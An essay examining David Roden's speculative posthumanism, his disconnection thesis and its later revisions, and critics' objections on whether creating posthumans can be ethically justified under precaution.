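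However, Laruelle also calls the Real the "Human-in-Person". In *Against Non-Philosophical Humanism*, a short piece on the blog synthetic zerØ, Roden (2018) objects that this brings anthropocentrism back. He follows the philosopher Ray Brassier, who accuses Laruelle of starting with an abstraction and then identifying it with concrete human experience. John Ó Maoilearca, a commentator on Laruelle, had defended the identification as a form of resistance to philosophies that define and judge people. Roden answers that such resistance presupposes a human being underneath the abstractions, whom disconnection or extinction could remove. He adds that it turns all technology into an extension of the human, which results only in "cyborg humanism".

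Patrick Jennings replied on the same blog on 15 November in *Terminal Abstraction and the Radically Human* (Jennings, 2018). He finds two misconceptions in Roden's summary of Brassier. He argues that Laruelle never describes the Real as empty or without relation, since the Real determines the world of philosophy without that world acting back on it. He also argues that Laruelle explicitly denies that the Human-in-Person is a biological or social individual whom scientists could study. Most of the essay is about Brassier, and Jennings says he isn't criticising posthumanism as such.

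Jennings's point about the Human-in-Person damages Roden's case. If the phrase doesn't refer to any flesh-and-blood human, the extinction of humans can't remove what it refers to. But then it is puzzling that Laruelle calls it human, and Jennings admits an ambiguity here. He also says that, for Laruelle, the crucial test of any thought is how far it frees human beings from the authorities that harass them. That aim is admirable, but it puts humans at the centre. Roden's charge therefore seems to hold for Laruelle's ethics, even if it fails against his account of the Real.

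Roden barely contested the details. A comment under Jennings's post, evidently by Roden, concedes that his use of non-philosophy may be "an exercise in ill-informed heresy" and says that its ethical project doesn't interest him. Still, in 2020 he and Bogna Konior contributed to *The End Times* (Konior, Smith and colleagues, 2020), the first issue of a journal of non-philosophy, alongside Laruelle, Ó Maoilearca and Katerina Kolozova. Roden had cited Kolozova's work for the view of technology he was attacking. In *The Artifact of Non-Humanity*, Kolozova (2021) has since contrasted her own Laruellean theory of the "non-human" with posthumanism.

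### What Roden gave up in 2018

By the time of this exchange, Roden had already used his arguments against his own theory. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, he asks what it means in general for an agent to maintain itself. An animal maintains itself by keeping its temperature and other conditions within certain limits. A hyperplastic would have no fixed limits, because nothing about it need stay the same except its ability to change. So he no longer requires that all agents maintain themselves. He now distinguishes the unbounded posthumanism of *Posthuman Life*, which still had a definite concept of an agent, from a limit version in which that concept is as indeterminate as possible.

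Having no general concept of an agent undermines the disconnection thesis, because Roden can't apply the rule that only agents disconnect. He accepts that his thesis "has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs". He also worries that the Wide Human is "another tautological assertion of human privilege". In the limit version, he no longer distinguishes the wide from the narrow human, or the Wide Human from the posthuman. Disconnection would get its meaning from being brought about, and he tentatively compares it to a Twitter hashtag. But people decide which posts carry a hashtag, and it is unclear what would guide them in deciding which events were disconnections.

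Roden may have conceded too much. By his own definition, anthropocentrism requires a superlative status for humans, and the Wide Human doesn't give us one. It sorts future agents by their relation to us without implying that we are better. Functional autonomy does limit what agents can be like, but only mildly, and it leaves room for most of the strangeness Roden cares about. The limit version removes the slight bias of the 2014 theory, but Roden can no longer say what the theory is about, whereas the 2014 version could be applied.

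His view of how well we might understand posthumans also seems to have shifted. In the 2012 chapter he denied that they would be uninterpretable in principle. He had argued in 2010 that a principled limit on human understanding presupposes a fixed human way of thinking, and that technology can change how we think. The hyperplastic need not be a retraction, though it looks like one. Roden says that it would be uninterpretable *for us*, which leaves open whether people who had altered themselves enough could understand it, and he doesn't say that all posthumans would be like that. The larger change is that, after the 2018 revision, Roden has no principled way of telling whether a posthuman we didn't understand had left the Wide Human. On the 2012 account, we could have known at least that much.

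## Whether the theory can guide decisions about technology

Roden's 2012 definition let him say what would count as a posthuman without saying what posthumans would be like. That leaves the ethical problem of how anyone can decide whether to risk creating something when nobody knows what it would be. Roden poses this problem at the start of the chapter and tries to solve it at the end.

### The posthuman impasse

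Roden thinks people have a duty to work out what their technology may lead to, so that they can make good outcomes more likely and avoid bad ones. Since technology might produce posthumans, people ought to ask whether creating them would be good or bad. He calls this *accounting* for posthumans. The alternative is *discounting* them, which means judging a technology only by its effects on humans and their modestly enhanced descendants.

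Roden argues that discounting posthumans is irresponsible because so much would be at stake for humans. But accounting for them may be impossible. Most public moral thinking applies to beings that can feel pain, and liberals such as John Rawls add the capacity to form and revise a plan of life. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that our sense of being a subject depends on having our senses and limbs in a single body. A swarm of mobile processing units might therefore have experiences but no sense of being a subject. If it couldn't experience itself as having a life that might go well or badly, it is hard to see how we would decide whether creating it was good.

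Roden takes an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade with one another too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to keep up, and inhabited planets are ground to dust for more "productive" uses. Roden thinks a real case might be much harder to judge than the fictional one, which Stross wrote so that readers would know it is dreadful. He adds that we can't assume a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

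Perhaps we can't rank those two worlds. But the people on the planets have lives of a kind we understand very well, and we don't need to know how good posthuman lives are to know that killing those people would wrong them. Although the impasse prevents a complete verdict on a posthuman future, we can still judge much of what that future would do to us.

### Roden's way out

Roden's solution in the 2012 chapter runs roughly as follows:

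1. We have a duty to assess what our technology may produce, and it may produce posthumans.
2. Nobody can infer what a disconnection would be like from the conditions that precede it.
3. So nobody can assess posthumans until a disconnection is at least under way.
4. Once it is under way, assessment may become possible, because nothing makes posthumans incomprehensible in principle.
5. So if we have an interest in assessing posthumans, we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

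The claim about prediction relies on what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls diachronic emergence. A feature is diachronically emergent if it results from a process that takes time and nobody can predict it from the starting state without letting the process run. Conway's Game of Life, though not Roden's example, illustrates this with a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few simple rules. For many starting patterns, the only way to find out what will happen is to run the program. Anyone who has watched one run can predict what the same pattern will do next time. Roden likewise thinks that people who had observed one disconnection could predict others of the same type.

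Roden gives three reasons for expecting disconnections to be like this. They would be unprecedented, and they might come from many technologies with little in common. The third reason is that only a working prototype can prove for certain that a technology is feasible, and by the time someone has built the relevant one, the process may be about to start. Roden argued in the 2011 abstract that simulation might not avoid this problem, because any simulation good enough to predict a disconnection might be powerful enough to set off a singularity itself.

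He is more hopeful about what happens afterwards. The technology that created posthumans might also create go-betweens, such as people who can think both in sentences and in whatever medium the posthumans use. "Posthuman Studies" could then grow from speculation into a working field of research.

Roden overstates how little we could know about posthumans beforehand. We know that cells in the Game of Life will only ever turn on and off, even when we can't predict where a complicated pattern will end up. Roden defines posthumans as able to keep going and reproduce without us, so we already know that withdrawing our support wouldn't stop them and that their numbers might grow. A fairly crude simulation might show how quickly self-copying machines would use up a scarce metal. We still wouldn't know what posthumans experience or value, which is a serious gap, but other things matter morally too.

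### From an interest in knowing to a reason to act

Even if nobody could predict anything about posthumans, it wouldn't follow that we should create them. Prospective parents ought to think about how a child of theirs would fare, but this gives them no reason to have one, and they neglect no duty if they decide against it. Likewise, people who decided not to create posthumans would neglect no duty.

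Roden's argument also has an internal difficulty. He bases the duty to assess posthumans on the aim of getting good outcomes and avoiding bad ones, but an assessment made only after posthumans exist comes too late to serve that aim for the first of them. It might still help people decide whether to make more, or how to treat the ones they had made, unless the first disconnection killed everyone. An interest in knowing can justify a small or reversible loss, which is why researchers try new medicines on a few volunteers, but it can't plausibly justify risking everyone's death.

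Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, makes a related objection to Bostrom's claim that becoming posthuman could be good for us. A person who has never been kite-surfing can have reasons to try it, because she can find out that it's safe and she knows she likes flying. Vaccari argues that we have no such reasons for becoming posthuman. Posthumanity would result from countless separate choices, made for different reasons, so a person who endorsed it wouldn't know what she was endorsing. He concludes that an unknown "cannot be a reason, let alone a good one".

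Vaccari's objection is too strong as a general rule, since unknowns give people reasons to investigate. Roden promises no benefits, and his reason for making posthumans is to investigate the unknown. But unknowns are usually a reason to investigate carefully and keep the option of turning back, which a disconnection may not allow. Vaccari's objection also applies to opponents of enhancement who are sure that posthumanity would be dreadful, since they are guessing too.

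Roden could say that posthumans may come whatever we decide, so abstaining would not avoid the risk. In 2011 he argued that becoming posthuman would be better than watching it happen, because participants might be able to shape posthuman life rather than leave it to others. This is a better argument than the one from wanting to know, but its strength depends on how likely posthumans are if nobody tries to make them, and Roden gives no estimate. It also requires participants to foresee the effects of their choices to some degree, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can predict a disconnection.

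### The precautionary objection

Roden considers an objection based on the precautionary principle. Every version of this principle places a heavier burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause extensive harm than on people who oppose it. Some disconnections could be very bad for humans, and nobody can show in advance that a given one won't be. So it seems wrong to seek a disconnection in order to assess it.

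Roden replies that this depends on how strict the principle is. A maximal version forbids anything whose long-range effects are at all uncertain. Following Buchanan, he argues that this would rule out almost every decision about technology, including a decision to abandon one, which might be disastrous because we depend on technical systems. A selective version requires reasonable evidence of possible harm before anyone takes precautions. But if disconnections are emergent, the evidence won't be available until one is close. Roden compares this to Frege and Boole's nineteenth-century work on formal languages, which later became the basis of programming languages. No forecaster of the time could have predicted its effects. He concludes that even cautious people have to put themselves in a position to detect the danger, and that trying to create posthumans is therefore compatible with reasonable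 precaution.

He is right about the maximal version. But the example of Frege and Boole shows only that some warnings will come too late. An engineer who is building machines to mine ore, refine it and copy themselves without human help is much closer to a disconnection than Boole was to a computer. Roden defines disconnection in terms of independence from human support, so a regulator could flag any project that aimed at such independence. This would catch some disconnections, though it would miss slower and stranger routes, such as a shared medium of thought that gradually displaced language.

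Even if people can recognise the danger only when they have a working prototype, that doesn't favour going ahead either. They should build prototypes one at a time, at a stage where they can still stop, and examine each before continuing. They could then detect the danger, as Roden wants, without creating any posthumans. If there were no safe place to stop between the prototype and the disconnection, that would be a reason not to build the prototype.

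### Searle's ethical objections

According to Routledge's page for *Posthuman Life*, only a truly speculative posthumanism can support an ethics adequate to technology's power to transform us. That makes it fair to ask Roden for guidance, but Searle, in his Utopia or Dystopia review, has trouble finding any. He doesn't see how speculative posthumanism helps anyone regulate against existential risks, which could end the human future and very likely any posthuman future with it. He also finds it hard to reconcile Roden's openness to unfamiliar paths of development with two projects he thinks extremely important: subjecting technology to stricter, democratically agreed ethical limits, and building moral philosophy into machines so that they can make ethical decisions without us.

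A theory of posthumans doesn't need to include a policy on asteroids, but a disconnection could itself be an existential risk. Searle's criticism is fair here, because Roden won't say whether a world without humans would be worse. It is less clear that the theory conflicts with democratic control. A parliament could accept that posthumans might be very strange and still ban the technologies most likely to produce them. Building ethics into machines might also be a way to influence posthumans before they separated from us, although Roden would doubt that the values were sure to last.

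Searle also complains that Roden neglects the lessons of history. As Searle reads him, Roden thinks that because humans have no essence, we should be free to create whatever posthumans we want. Searle compares this to a parent who had a difficult youth and refuses to use its lessons in raising children. He argues that humanity has made moral progress and knows that thinking beings suffer more than they need to, so any posthumans we create should suffer less than we do. He particularly fears posthumans that emerge from military or corporate competition, where the most resources go.

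Roden doesn't hold the permissive view that Searle attributes to him. In 2012 he accepted a duty to avoid bad outcomes and a moderate precautionary principle, neither of which makes sense if everything is allowed. He never argues that we may do as we like because we have no essence. Searle's description is closer to the 2011 abstract, where Roden says that anything short of a commitment to engineering posthumans involves an uninformed rejection of their value, but his premise there is our ignorance of posthuman lives.

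Searle's proposed rule about suffering is useful despite the misreading. We might not recognise suffering in a being with no sense of self, but we could apply the rule to genetically altered people or animals, whose pain would be much like ours.

In a comment under the review, Roden thanked Searle and expressed some sympathy with his criticism of the disconnection thesis, but didn't respond to the ethical objections. Searle returned to the subject in a later comment, after listening to a discussion between Roden and Justin Murphy. He thought splitting humanity into several species would be dangerous because it could weaken our moral unity, worsen inequality and bring back forms of exploitation that had been disappearing. But he also thought such splits were probably inevitable, and that treating posthumans as inhuman would be even more dangerous than creating them. He argued that we should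 see them as "in some profound sense, our children". He credited Roden with this point, though the disconnection thesis implies nothing about what we would owe a posthuman.

### Raus on morality and control

What we could expect from posthumans in return depends partly on whether they would be moral agents. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Raus warns that if they were agents but not moral agents, morality as we know it might be near its end. As he reads Roden's book, autonomous beings choose their moral principles by reflecting and deliberating, so posthumans might be more moral than we are because they might be better at both. Raus objects that this account omits moral motivation and emotion.

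Raus is right to object that the Kantian account is too narrow as a view of morality. A being might work out what kindness requires and have no inclination to be kind, so evidence that it reasoned well about ethics would be weak evidence that it would behave well. The Kantian account can't be Roden's view of agency in general, though, because his minimal agent doesn't have to deliberate at all.

Raus largely agrees with Roden about our control over technology. Roden describes technology as self-augmenting, because a technique developed in one field tends to lead to more techniques in others. Progress comes from many small causes that nobody oversees. Raus accepts that we may therefore lack the control that precaution requires. Halting all technical progress would avoid the problem, but he considers that unrealistic and probably undesirable.

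Control comes in degrees, though. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, although nobody directs biology as a whole. Vaccari quotes an example of a more ordinary loss of control. If fifty people out of a hundred enhance themselves and win more of the available jobs, the other fifty have to do the same or fall behind. Many people end up enhancing themselves when they would have preferred not to. Nobody planned this, but a rule binding all hundred could prevent it.

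A lack of control would also undermine Roden's own conclusion. If nobody can steer technology away from bad posthumans, nobody can steer it towards good ones either, and it is unclear how we could act on an interest in creating them.

Raus finds it somewhat surprising that the book ends so optimistically. Roden writes that an apparent moral danger "could be an opportunity to explore morally considerable states of being", but it could also be as dangerous as it looks. If we really know nothing about posthumans in advance, we have no more reason for hope than for fear.

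### Nemura's ethics of disconnection

In her 2023 paper *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞* (roughly, "The ethics that has emerged in the posthuman situation"), Naomi Nemura (根村) tries to build an ethics from the same book. According to Nemura, Roden offers his ethics to clarify a problem, not to issue commands. The problem is how to remain functionally autonomous when nobody ultimately controls the technology we depend on. Roden's answer is to become as capable and adaptable as possible, exploring the posthuman possibilities that support functional autonomy and avoiding the others. He considers adaptability valuable only while technical change is out of control, not good in itself. Roden's answer is more evidence against Searle's reading, since it gives him a reason to reject some posthuman possibilities.

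Nemura treats the self as an assemblage, a whole whose parts can detach and join other wholes. On her account, a self survives by being able to break off old relationships and form new ones as circumstances change. She holds that a being that can't do this has lost the power of life, and that a world where breaking away no longer helped anyone survive would be a dystopia. She thinks this ethics could include animals and robots, because a being can be functionally autonomous without a concept of itself. People might come to see their relationships with animals and robots as different from human relationships but equal to them.

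Nemura acknowledges that Roden's ethics is descriptive and that people will have to choose whether to adopt it. To explain why they might, she cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that people devised morality because they had limited sympathy for one another and needed to avoid endless, life-threatening conflict. She suggests that if the will to preserve themselves led humans to morality, disconnection could be the starting point of a posthuman ethics.

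Mackie's account may support the opposite conclusion. People with limited sympathy have reason to accept moral limits when they are vulnerable to one another and gain by cooperating. A disconnected posthuman wouldn't need our cooperation, and a powerful one might have little to fear from us, so self-preservation would give it no reason to restrain itself. The ability to survive by changing one's relationships also doesn't settle what one owes to the people one leaves, since a successful swindler has that ability too.

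Nemura also uses "disconnection" for the breaking of ties in general, whereas Roden's definition concerns departure from the Wide Human. Her broader use may suit an ethics of everyday life, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to risk creating posthumans. In 2018 Roden stopped requiring agents to maintain themselves, so his later theory no longer supports the value she builds on.

### How Roden's conclusion changed

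In the 2011 abstract, Roden concluded that speculative posthumanism implies "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". He argued that precaution is justified only when people know the worst case, which nobody can know for posthumans. This is a poor argument, because a householder can sensibly insure against fire without knowing how bad the worst possible fire would be. Extinction may not be the worst thing posthumans could cause, but it is bad enough to justify precaution.

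Roden had dropped this requirement by 2012, when he accepted that reasonable evidence of possible harm could justify precaution. He still said that we have an interest in making or becoming posthumans, but he now concluded only that trying to do so was compatible with a moderate precautionary principle, and this compatibility does not imply a duty to try.

By 2018, Roden thought that no "state politics" of disconnection was possible. A political decision needs a settled group to make it, and a decision to become posthuman could change both who belongs to the group and how its members judge. If citizens voted to alter the way they think, they might later approve of the result for reasons they would once have rejected, and it isn't clear whether their earlier or later judgement should count. Roden had called the last section of the 2012 chapter "Resolving the Impasse", but he now described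 this problem as the ethical impasse of the posthuman, and even of modernity. He still held that people could evaluate posthuman prospects only by bringing them about, but he didn't repeat his claim that they therefore had an interest in doing so.

"Impossible" is too strong. Parliaments elected only by men gave women the vote, and so changed who would judge that decision later. Governments also decide how to educate children who will one day vote on education. Neither decision had a neutral body to make it, but states decided anyway, some better than others. Roden is right that nobody could consult everyone a disconnection would affect, since some of them don't exist yet and might not share our standards. A government could accept this and still refuse to let a laboratory risk the lives of people who exist now.
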